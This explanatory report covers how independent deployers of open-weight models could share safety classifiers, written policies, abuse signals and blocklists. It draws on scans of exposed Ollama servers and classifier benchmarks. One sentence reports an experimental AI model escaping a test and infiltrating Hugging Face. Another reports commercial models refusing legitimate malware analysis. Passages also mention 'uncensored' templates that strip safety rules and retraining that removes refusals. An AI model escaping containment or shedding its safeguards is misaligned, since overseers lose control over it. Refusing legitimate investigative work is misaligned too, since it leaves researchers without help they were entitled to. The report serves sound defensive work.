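# Sharing safety filters among independent deployers of open-weight AI models

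## Who runs open-weight models, and where a filter can act

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. A deployer is a person or organisation that runs such a model, for itself or for others. There are many thousands of deployers, from cloud companies to hobbyists with a single graphics card, and each decides independently whether to check what users ask and what the model produces.

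Deployers can use safety classifiers and blocklists to help prevent misuse. A safety classifier is a second model that labels a prompt or an output as allowed or not under some policy. A blocklist is a published list of accounts, addresses or files to refuse. Both take money and skill to maintain, and both depend on examples of abuse, which small deployers rarely see. In shared filtering, independent deployers pool classifiers, blocklists and abuse reports without handing decisions to a central authority. Mail server operators have pooled lists of spam sources this way since the 1990s. How much this approach could do for open-weight models depends on who runs them and where between the developer and the user someone can refuse a request.

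### From developer to user

The developer trains the model and uploads the weights to a model hub, a download site such as Hugging Face. A host (or inference provider) downloads the weights, runs the model on its own machines and sells access. A router such as OpenRouter puts many hosts behind one interface and passes each request to one of them. An application, such as a coding assistant, sends its users' prompts to a router or a host and shows them the responses. Any of the intermediaries can be absent. For example, someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop is the host, the application's operator and the user.

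| Who | What they can filter | Who can switch the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the refusals it trains into the model, a classifier published beside the weights | Anyone who holds the weights, with more or less effort |
| Model hub | Uploaded files and the accounts that upload them | The hub, for its own site only |
| Host | Customer accounts, prompts, outputs | The host |
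| Router | Customer accounts, prompts, outputs, and which hosts it lists | The router; a customer can also go straight to a host |
| Application | User accounts, prompts, outputs, and the tools it lets the model use | The application's operator |
| User with a downloaded copy | Prompts and outputs on their own machine | The user |

A filter on prompts or outputs constrains an abuser only if someone else runs it. Hosts, routers and applications are able to do this because they handle other people's requests. A classifier that ships beside the weights is a separate program, so a deployer can disable it by not running it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this step trivial. Removing refusals trained into the model takes some retraining, but thousands of models altered in this way are already in circulation.

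Hubs and routers have a different sort of leverage, since they choose whom to list. A hub can take down a file, which makes it harder to find but leaves existing copies in use. A router can drop a host. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that OpenRouter delisted 125 "zero data retention" endpoints after the security firm Dragos found that some providers were not keeping that promise. A router could presumably do the same to hosts that ignore abuse. Privacy and abuse prevention conflict somewhat, because a host that keeps no prompts can filter a request as it arrives but cannot look for patterns later.

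Applications control what a model may access, which matters more as models take actions as well as answer questions. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives. A host that sees only text may not know whether the output will go into an essay or a command line.

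The developer's own monitoring does not cover these deployments. When a company serves a closed model, every prompt goes to machines it controls or supervises, so it can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model quickly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Downloaded weights run on the deployer's hardware, so no prompt needs to go back to the developer, and no correction reaches the copy unless the deployer fetches it. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing that model, it would have no reliable way to stop people from using existing copies.

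### How many deployers there are

Open-weight models are now widely used. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. These figures don't measure how many deployers there are. The only direct counts come from internet scans for servers that their owners have left open.

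The best-known scan is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which the research arm of the security company SentinelOne carried out with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines. The Hacker News (2026) covered it in January. The scan looked for Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally answers only requests from the machine it runs on, but one changed setting opens it to the whole internet, and it asks for no login. Over 293 days the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. (A "host" in this study is any machine that answered, whether or not anyone sells access to it.)

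Most of those machines appeared only intermittently. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while 36% of hosts appeared exactly once. Just over 48% of all hosts advertised tool calling, which means the model can issue instructions for other software to carry out. This doesn't establish that the owner has connected the model to anything dangerous. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts running standard "uncensored" prompt templates, which instruct the model to drop its safety rules. It treats this number as a lower bound because it could read only the prompts that servers disclosed.

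Between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method, had no usable label for their type of network. SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. This probably understates how hard it is to contact owners, since a label such as "consumer internet provider" identifies a company with millions of customers but not the customer who runs the server.

In a separate academic study, *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed the whole of the older IPv4 address space daily from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, close to the SentinelLABS figure, but on most days only about 10,500 to 16,800 answered. The median address appeared on five days. A machine is counted again each time its internet provider gives it a new address, so the yearly totals overstate the number of deployers, perhaps by a lot.

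The two studies also give different impressions of where these servers are. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. Xu and colleagues found that cloud and hosting companies dominated, with the ten largest providers accounting for 46.69% of observations when each address was counted once for every day it appeared. Much of the gap likely comes from this daily counting, which gives more weight to rented servers that stay on than to the many home machines that are online intermittently. Rented servers are the easier case for filtering because a cloud company has a contract with the customer and can send a warning or cut off access.

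Both scans are best read as samples of careless deployers, because they miss most of the deployments a shared filter should cover. Xu and colleagues list several kinds of missed servers: those behind firewalls, home routers or login pages, those on the newer IPv6 addresses, and those using a non-default port. Their results also don't directly cover other serving programs such as vLLM. Commercial hosts, which require an account and a key, do not show up as open Ollama servers, and neither does a private copy on a criminal's own machine.

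Larger published counts should also be interpreted carefully. Censys counted nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up from roughly 164,000 the previous October (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a tool for automating office workflows that can connect to a model but does not serve one.

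### Misuse in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs built for authorised security testing that direct a model to probe a target, learn from each failure and try again. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that, according to the NCSC, these tools had cut attackers' costs, largely because they are widely available and work with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex, which the NCSC named as the predominant framework, was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October.

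The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The warning shows that attackers want cheap open models, but not how many rent a model from a host, where a filter could stop them, and how many run their own copy, where it could not. The agency also did not separate open models from illicit resale, so there is no figure for the share of these attacks that better filtering by deployers might have affected.

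### Willing, indifferent and unwilling deployers

Some deployers would filter misuse if doing so were cheap and easy enough. Mozilla asked developers what they found hard about open models, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, and 22% a lack of specialised support. The question was about open models in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about filtering. Still, a team that struggles to keep its model up to date is unlikely to train its own safety classifier or keep track of new ways to bypass one.

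Other deployers have no objection to a filter but will not spend an afternoon installing one. Their record on security updates gives some idea of how common this indifference is. For five known flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running a version older than the fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded in place. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, but even excluding those, the upgrade rate stays below 9%. A scan by the security firm Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 also suggests indifference. It found 7,675 open Ollama servers, of which 4,209 (54.8%) carried signs of access by strangers, usually models that somebody else had apparently loaded or created (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Some of those traces dated from June and nobody had removed them.

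Unwilling deployers have decided against filtering. They include the 201 hosts with "uncensored" templates, criminals who run a model for their own use, and some people with good reasons to avoid filters. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall presents this as a problem for safeguards that developers control, but a shared filter that blocked malicious code regardless of purpose would have hindered the investigators just as much.

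Scans can't distinguish willing, indifferent and unwilling deployers, because their open servers look much the same. The distinction matters because pooling filters mainly helps willing deployers, by making it easier to do what they already want to do. Indifferent deployers will have a filter only if their software or hosting company turns it on by default, and unwilling deployers will remove it.

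### What pooling can gain

A simple calculation shows how much willing deployers could benefit, and which assumptions that depends on. Suppose an abuser opens an account with a deployer that catches each harmful request with probability 0.2 and closes the account at the first catch. On average, the first catch comes on the fifth request (1/0.2), so four requests succeed before it. For a detection probability *p*, the expected number of successes is (1 − *p*)/*p*.

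The abuser then moves to the next deployer, which doesn't know that the abuser was caught. The abuser gets about 4,000 requests through in total if 1,000 deployers act alone, but only about four if all 1,000 block the abuser as soon as one of them catches it.

But those four successes come from one identity, and an abuser can return under another, so the value of sharing abuse signals depends heavily on what a new identity costs. With sharing, an abuser needs 1,000 identities to get 4,000 successes. If each identity requires a phone number and a payment card and costs $10 to set up, that is $10,000, or $2.50 per success. Without sharing, one $10 identity would have produced all 4,000 at a quarter of a cent each, so sharing makes each success a thousand times more expensive. If an identity costs 10 cents, the same thousandfold increase raises the cost of a success to only 2.5 cents, and if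 identities are free, the gain disappears.

The other assumptions are optimistic too. Sharing is never instant, so an abuser who sends one request to each of the 1,000 deployers in the same minute will get about 800 through before any signal can help. Not every deployer will join, and if 100 of the 1,000 stay out, the abuser still gets four successes from each of them, which raises the total for one identity from four to about 404. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, but an abuser who finds a wording that the filter misses can repeat it.

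Better detection helps independently of faster sharing. If deployers shared a classifier that caught half of all harmful requests, expected successes would fall from four to one per deployer, or from 4,000 to 1,000 overall, even if no deployer told another about an account. This benefit does not depend on knowing users' identities, which is important for small deployers. A commercial host that takes card payments has customer information worth sharing, but an open Ollama server with no login has only the internet address of each request, which an abuser can usually change for almost nothing.

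## Sharing classifiers and written policies

Of the forms of pooling, a shared classifier requires the least from a small deployer, who can download one without any agreement with other deployers or ongoing exchange of data. The classifier's usefulness depends on how much abuse it catches and how many harmless requests it blocks. Wrongly blocked requests are easy to overlook, but they are the harder problem for most deployers.

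### Before and after the model

When a prompt arrives, the deployer's software inserts it into the classifier's template, a fixed block of text that describes the task, and runs the classifier on the result. The classifier outputs a label such as "unsafe", often with a category such as weapons or self-harm. With many classifiers, the software can also read the probability of "unsafe", a score between 0 and 1, and compare it with a threshold the deployer has chosen. If the score is above the threshold, the user gets a refusal and the main model never runs. Otherwise the main model writes a response, and the software runs the classifier again on the prompt and response together before the user sees anything.

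Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, explains why a deployer might want to check both prompts and answers. Blocking a prompt early avoids running the main model, while checking the output can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. The output check is more awkward because it may mean holding back text that would otherwise appear to the user word by word, whereas a deployer can hide the input check's delay by running it alongside the main model.

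Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a deployer can check the reasoning as well as the prompt and the final response. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on all three. It scored them by F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags) with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and reaches 100% only if both do. The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning. In some cases a model refused a request after working out the harmful answer in its reasoning, so a deployer who shows users the reasoning should check it too.

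A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests. The general-purpose models that Hu used as moderators in *Safety-Flag* had an average confidence of 94% in their decisions but were right 74% of the time. A deployer therefore can't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of abuse, and has to test a threshold on labelled examples of its own traffic.

### Fixed policies and written policies

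In December 2023, Meta released the first Llama Guard, a Llama model trained further on examples that people had labelled using a set list of harms. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and covers 14 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, follow broadly the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier of this kind never receives the policy. It infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so anyone who wants different rules has to label new examples and retrain it.

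OpenAI released its alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, on 29 October 2025. The model takes a written policy and the content to judge, then writes out its reasoning followed by a conclusion. A deployer can edit the policy and apply the new version to the next request without retraining the model. OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

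A policy in this sense is about a page of instructions. The one Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests lists nine kinds of prohibited content, including weapons and malware, and distinguishes a request for help with harm from a "benign mention" of a sensitive subject. It ends with six examples and their correct labels. For instance, asking how to build a pipe bomb violates the policy, but asking which terrorist attacks were the deadliest does not.

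The two designs are not entirely distinct. *LPG* (2026) classes Google's ShieldGemma as a fixed-policy classifier that cannot adapt to custom rules, but Artificial Analysis ran a larger version with a custom guideline, as Google's documentation allows. Many classifiers accept a new policy as input but may not follow it.

The design affects what deployers can usefully pass to one another:

| What deployers share | With a fixed-policy classifier | With a policy-reading classifier |
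|---|---|---|
| Weights | The rules come with the weights, so every deployer gets the same ones | The weights supply the ability to apply rules, and each deployer still needs a policy |
| Written policy | Guides the people who label examples, but has no effect until someone retrains | Takes effect as soon as a deployer loads it |
| Labelled examples | Training material, usually by the thousand | A few go into the policy as illustrations, and the rest are useful for testing |
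| Threshold | Transfers only between deployers with similar traffic | Often absent, because the output is a verdict |
| Test set | Measures misses and false positives before a deployer switches the filter on | Does the same, and also shows whether an edit to the policy made things worse |

Labelled examples are the hardest to share because they often contain text that users typed. Written policies are the easiest because they contain no user data, and a deployer can read one before adopting it and delete the rules it disagrees with.

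### What gpt-oss-safeguard can do

The main result in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) comes from an internal test that gave each model several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert label under every policy. The larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5%. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has kept internal, scored 52.2%.

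These figures understate the classifiers' accuracy on each policy, because all-or-nothing scoring compounds small errors. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten, a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. On two public datasets with a single label per item, the larger model's F1 was 82.9% and 79.3%. It lost its lead over gpt-5-thinking on the second, a set of real chatbot prompts called ToxicChat, where gpt-5-thinking reached 81.0%.

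OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard has two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, especially on complex risks, and reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and sends only suspicious items to Safety Reasoner, which sometimes reviews them after the user has the answer. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

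This burden would be greater for small deployers. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger model needs an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. TechInformed reported that the smaller one runs on a card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A hobbyist could own one such card, but is probably already using its memory for the main model.

Policy-reading classifiers also have trouble with complicated policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 conversations and asked models to name exactly which rules each one broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named the exact set in 38.6% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 2.0% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average policy to about 29 rules. Accuracy rose to 42.3% when the classifier judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already laid out, but that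 takes about 29 runs per conversation instead of one. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, scored 54.0% on the simple policies and 35.3% on the complicated ones.

The 2.0% overstates how badly a filter that only blocks or allows would do, because such a filter doesn't have to identify the exact set of broken rules. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that deployers who write policies for others should keep the rules short and independent of one another. The results also show that the same policy can produce different decisions on different models, so two deployers who share a policy have the same filter only if they also run the same classifier with the same settings.

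### How the classifiers compare

The comparison by Artificial Analysis is the most relevant to a deployer choosing a classifier, because it covers both accuracy and delay and comes from a company that doesn't make one. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers tested, but describes its analysis as independent. Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. To measure delay, the testers sent 450 prompts one at a time and recorded the full time to an answer, using the same class of hardware for all but one model. They found no single best classifier, as some caught more harmful prompts but blocked more harmless ones, while others missed more harmful prompts but blocked fewer harmless ones.

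Two academic comparisons from 2026 show how much the ranking depends on the test data. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 classifiers on 79,331 samples. Wu and colleagues used 1,993 prompts. Five of the classifiers in both studies had these F1 scores on prompts:

| Classifier | Harsh and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 75.6% | 88.3% |
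| WildGuard, 7B | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 58.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 38.0% | 87.0% |

The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is large. Harsh and colleagues found that it caught only 25% of harmful samples, and they therefore warn against classifiers that flag too little. But 85% of their samples come from a collection of text fragments that an automated tool had scored for toxicity. Rude sentences differ from requests for help with a crime, and a classifier could reasonably let many rude sentences through. The harmful prompts that Wu and colleagues used were mostly closer to what a deployer worries about, but their safe prompts came from a separate source, which may have made harmful and safe prompts easier to tell apart.

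Results also depend on how a classifier's labels are scored. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. With this scoring, Qwen3Guard came first, catching 84% of harmful samples, but by their numbers it also flagged about 46% of the safe ones. If they had counted "controversial" as safe, it would have caught only 47% of harmful samples.

The available figures on delay mostly come from developers testing their own products against others. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its own classifier and 152.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The same HiveTraceGuard-Pro weights took 32.8 milliseconds under another server configuration, so differences of a factor of two may have little to do with the classifier. *LPG* puts the overhead of reasoning at three to four times the delay of classifiers that answer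 directly.

Newer designs are meant to keep this flexibility without the delay. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a policy question and answers yes or no in a single pass. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that runs several checks in one pass, covering prompt safety, response safety, 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). For a text chatbot, false positives are a bigger concern than any of these delays, which are small compared with the seconds a long answer takes.

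### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a host handles 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 0.1% are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if a share *p* of requests is abusive, and the classifier flags a share *r* of abusive requests and a share *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are right is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When abuse is rare, most requests are harmless, so even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than true ones.

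The 1% false-positive rate in this example is optimistic. Wu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers and singled out PolyGuard-8B as the one with low error rates of both kinds on prompts. It caught 90.4% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, the host would get about 91,000 false alarms, and only 1% of all its alarms would be right. *Exstill* (2026) reports false-alarm rates, on one of its measures, of 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard, compared with 9.8% for its own classifier. Test sets of this kind often include harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. But for half of the alarms in the example to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, a hundredth of PolyGuard's.

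A large company can pay people to sort the alarms. At one minute each, 10,890 alarms take about 180 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. Reviewers can also concentrate on the doubtful cases. Hu found that when people took over the half of the items on which a model was least confident, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%.

A deployer with no reviewers has to let the classifier's decision stand, so the action an alarm triggers matters most. If an alarm blocks one response, a harmless user is annoyed but can rephrase. If it closes the account, the risk to harmless users grows quickly with each request. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The earlier calculation of the gains from pooling assumed that deployers close an account at the first catch, which at this rate would expel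 most regular users. Waiting for three alarms cuts the chance to about 8% but lets abusers continue for longer. Even 8% is optimistic, because false alarms are likely to cluster on particular people, such as nurses asking about overdoses or security researchers asking about malware.

Passing alarms on is riskier still. A deployer that reported every flagged user to others would be wrong about 11 times in 12.

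A second classifier can reduce false alarms without adding staff. Suppose the host sends its 10,890 flagged requests to a slower policy-reading model that confirms 90% of the abusive ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 810 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so 62% are right. The slower model runs on only 1.1% of the traffic, but the host now misses 190 abusive requests instead of 100. The gain would also be smaller in practice, because both models will often flag the same harmless requests.

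The same classifier's alarms can be correct far more often for another deployer. According to Artificial Analysis, about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts, which came from a public chatbot demonstration, were toxic. With that share of bad requests and the original error rates, 87% of alarms would be correct. A threshold that one deployer recommends may therefore be useless to another, so deployers who share a classifier should also share its error rates on harmless traffic.

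### What ROOST distributes

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is the closest thing to a common supplier of these tools. It launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) lists what it released in its first ten months. Osprey, which the chat company Discord donated, is software for investigating incidents. Coop, which ROOST acquired from the company Cove, gives human moderators a queue of cases to review and can file reports of child sexual abuse material in the form the US clearing house requires. ROOST also keeps a public directory of open-source safety tools. François acknowledges that some of the most urgently needed tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable at the end of 2025.

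ROOST worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, and the ROOST Model Community started at the same time. It is a public code repository and discussion group where people who use open safety models exchange policies, test results and integrations. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes the community's first hackathon, which 75 people attended in December 2025. One team tested how the classifier behaves when the policy is not in English, and another built an assistant for handling appeals.

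OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-safeguard, just as no developer can recall an open-weight model. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents this permanence as a strength. It is one for deployers who worry about depending on OpenAI, but it also means that OpenAI cannot recall a version with a serious flaw.

Uptake is hard to judge. Chang and colleagues reported over 40,000 monthly downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard some six weeks after its release. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b has had over 3 million a month, so most people who fetched OpenAI's open model probably did not fetch its open classifier. An older and much simpler classifier for sexual images had 90.5 million monthly downloads, which suggests that deployers will adopt a safety model widely when it is small and does one job. (Download counts include automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly,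 so none of these figures is a count of deployers.)

The Model Community's clearest example of policies shared as text came in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. The prompts should also work with other reasoning models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on the content. The licence lets developers change the policies, translate them and contribute their own, and everyone.ai has already written one on young people's overreliance on AI.

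These policies are useful because a two-person company is unlikely to employ an expert on adolescent development. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies. The announcement gives no error rates, so a deployer who adopts a policy still has to find out how often it blocks an ordinary question about dieting or a school essay on war. A shared set of correctly labeled test prompts would save every deployer from doing that separately.

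### Classifiers shared between small servers

Downloading a classifier from OpenAI or Meta is one-way sharing. The nearest test of whether small operators can also help one another comes from social media. Pleroma is a program for running a small microblogging server. Each server, or instance, has its own administrator and rules, but its users can follow people on other instances, so it receives posts from instances the administrator doesn't control. Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, collected 9.9 million posts from the 30 largest instances they could reach. About 12% were toxic according to Perspective, a Google service that scores text for rudeness.

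The researchers first trained a separate classifier for each instance. They chose a simple method based only on which words a post contains, because many instances run on hardware as small as a Raspberry Pi. The average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts) was 0.84 with labels for 80% of an instance's posts, but no volunteer administrator would label that many. The score was 0.52 with 500 labelled posts and 0.75 with 10,000, and reaching 0.80 took more than 10,000 on average.

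They then tried each classifier on the other instances' posts. The best one averaged 0.89. One from an adult-themed instance scored 0.95 on its own instance's posts but averaged 0.69 on the others, because it had learned from conversations that were nearly all about sex. So an instance needs a way to find suitable classifiers without reading everyone's posts.

In the team's system, ModPair, each instance publishes a list of numbers showing how characteristic each word is of its posts. Each instance compares its list with the others and downloads classifiers, about 3 megabytes each, from the three most similar instances. These classifiers then vote on each new post. ModPair raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.89, and 83% of its choices were among the three best available. It also handled careless labelling better. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random,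 ModPair's score fell by 4.4%, compared with 11.9% for a single local classifier.

Comparing all 1,360 instances the researchers had identified with one another would take about 1.8 million exchanges. Limiting each instance to the five others with which it shared the most followers cut this to 6,800 and lowered the average score by only 1.1%. ModPair uses no central server, so it is a fairly close model for what independent deployers of AI could do.

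There are reasons to discount the results somewhat. The labels came from Perspective instead of from administrators, so all 30 instances used the same definition of toxicity. Bin Zia and colleagues partly addressed this by marking each instance's favourite topic as acceptable there, which lowered ModPair's performance by only 2.2%, but real disagreements between administrators may be more complicated. Posts also travel between instances, so a borrowed classifier may have trained on some of the test posts. Some of the improvement probably comes from having three classifiers vote, which tends to help wherever the classifiers come from. The team tested on stored posts, with nobody trying to evade the filter or supply a bad classifier.

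For AI deployers, the finding about similarity seems the most useful. A host that serves programmers would probably gain more from another coding host's classifier than from a general one. The labelling figures are less applicable. Modern classifiers start from a language model and need far fewer examples than classifiers that count words. But abuse of an AI model is much rarer than rudeness on Pleroma, so a small host may take a long time to collect its first hundred cases.

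### Training together without pooling the data

ModPair combines finished classifiers, while federated training lets many deployers train a single classifier together without sharing their examples. A coordinating server sends the current model to all participants. Each participant trains it on its own labelled prompts and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to participants with more examples, and sends out the updated model for another round. If three participants hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, their changes count for 10%, 30% and 60% of the average.

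Federated learning would suit safety classifiers well in principle, because deployers are reluctant to share the training examples. Recent research, however, has mostly used the method to train chat models, with safety classifiers as an aid. In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025), for example, the server distributes Llama Guard 3 to the participants, who use it to remove harmful examples before they train. There appears to be no published case of independent deployers training a safety classifier together in this way.

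Other work deals with participants who send harmful updates on purpose. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) simulates training in which 20% to 50% of participants are malicious, and uses a small classifier to separate harmful updates from benign ones. In *Safe-FCL* (2026), the server similarly estimates each participant's risk from the updates they submit, without labels showing who is malicious.

Both defences require the server to inspect each participant's parameter changes individually, which puts privacy at risk because those changes can reveal some of the words in the training examples. Cryptographic methods can show the server only the combined changes, but that leaves it with much less information for detecting saboteurs. Someone also has to run the server, choose who may join and decide what counts as suspicious. For deployers who want to avoid a central authority, exchanging finished classifiers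 and written policies is simpler for now because each deployer can test what it receives and decline to use it.

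## Blocklists that deployers look up

Unlike a safety classifier, which checks what a user sends, a blocklist records who has caused trouble before. Mail servers look up senders in shared blocklists. Anyone can publish a list and each receiver chooses which ones to use, so the method needs no central authority, and deployers of open-weight models could copy most of it. Researchers have measured how much these lists miss and whom they block by mistake, and several lists caused problems when their operators stopped running them.

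### One lookup, step by step

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. Other network managers wanted to use the list but weren't prepared to load it into their routers. Rand and Vixie therefore published it through the domain name system (DNS), which computers normally use to turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), or RFC 5782, documents the method. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses a list at bad.example.com:

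1. The mail server reverses the four numbers of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It appends the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It looks up that name in DNS.
4. If the address is on the list, the reply is a code that looks like an address, usually 127.0.0.2. Otherwise the reply is that no such name exists.
5. The server can also fetch a text record with the reason for the listing, often including a link, and pass it on to the sender when it rejects the message.

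The numbers go in reverse because DNS names run from the specific to the general. This puts the broadest part of the address next to the list's domain, so one wildcard entry can cover a block of 256 neighbouring addresses. The code begins with 127 because 127 addresses refer to the machine that uses them, so a program that mistakes the code for a real address will not send traffic to someone else's machine. Other codes can indicate different reasons for a listing. If a list uses 127.0.0.2 for one kind of abuse and 127.0.0.4 for another, an address listed for both gets 127.0.0.6, and a receiver can act on only one of them.

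This design scaled well partly because of caching. Each reply carries a time limit, and the receiver's own DNS server reuses the reply until it expires. If the limit is 15 minutes, a server that gets 600 messages from one address in an hour needs only about four lookups. Heavy users can keep a private copy of the whole list. Lookups also take much less computation than analyzing the content of messages, and West, Aviv and colleagues report that well-regarded lists can filter over 80% of spam without that analysis.

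Traditionally, receivers did not need an account either, but this is changing. Spamhaus, which publishes some of the best-known lists, does not allow free queries from DNS servers that it cannot attribute to anyone. It began blocking queries from Microsoft's network in April 2025, and Spamhaus (2026) gave users on Oracle's network until 15 April 2026 to move to another service. The replacement is also free, but users must register for a key, which Spamhaus uses to count their queries.

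The receiver decides whether to reject a message, quarantine it or ignore the listing. Even so, Levine warns that anyone who uses a list entrusts part of their server's management to the list's operators. The operators can also estimate from the queries how much mail each address sends. A model host that looked up its users on a public list would similarly disclose their addresses to the list's operators, unless it kept its own copy of the list.

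### How addresses get onto a list

Many spam lists rely on traps, which are email addresses that belong to nobody. *Shades of Grey* (Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, 2008) explains that spammers collect these addresses from web pages, and that a list adds any machine that writes to more than a set number of traps. Other lists pool reports. DShield, for example, combines firewall logs from many organisations and lists the sources that pass a threshold.

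Some operators search for dangerous machines instead of waiting for them to cause harm. *BotScan*, for example, probes the internet for the servers that control botnets (networks of hijacked devices).

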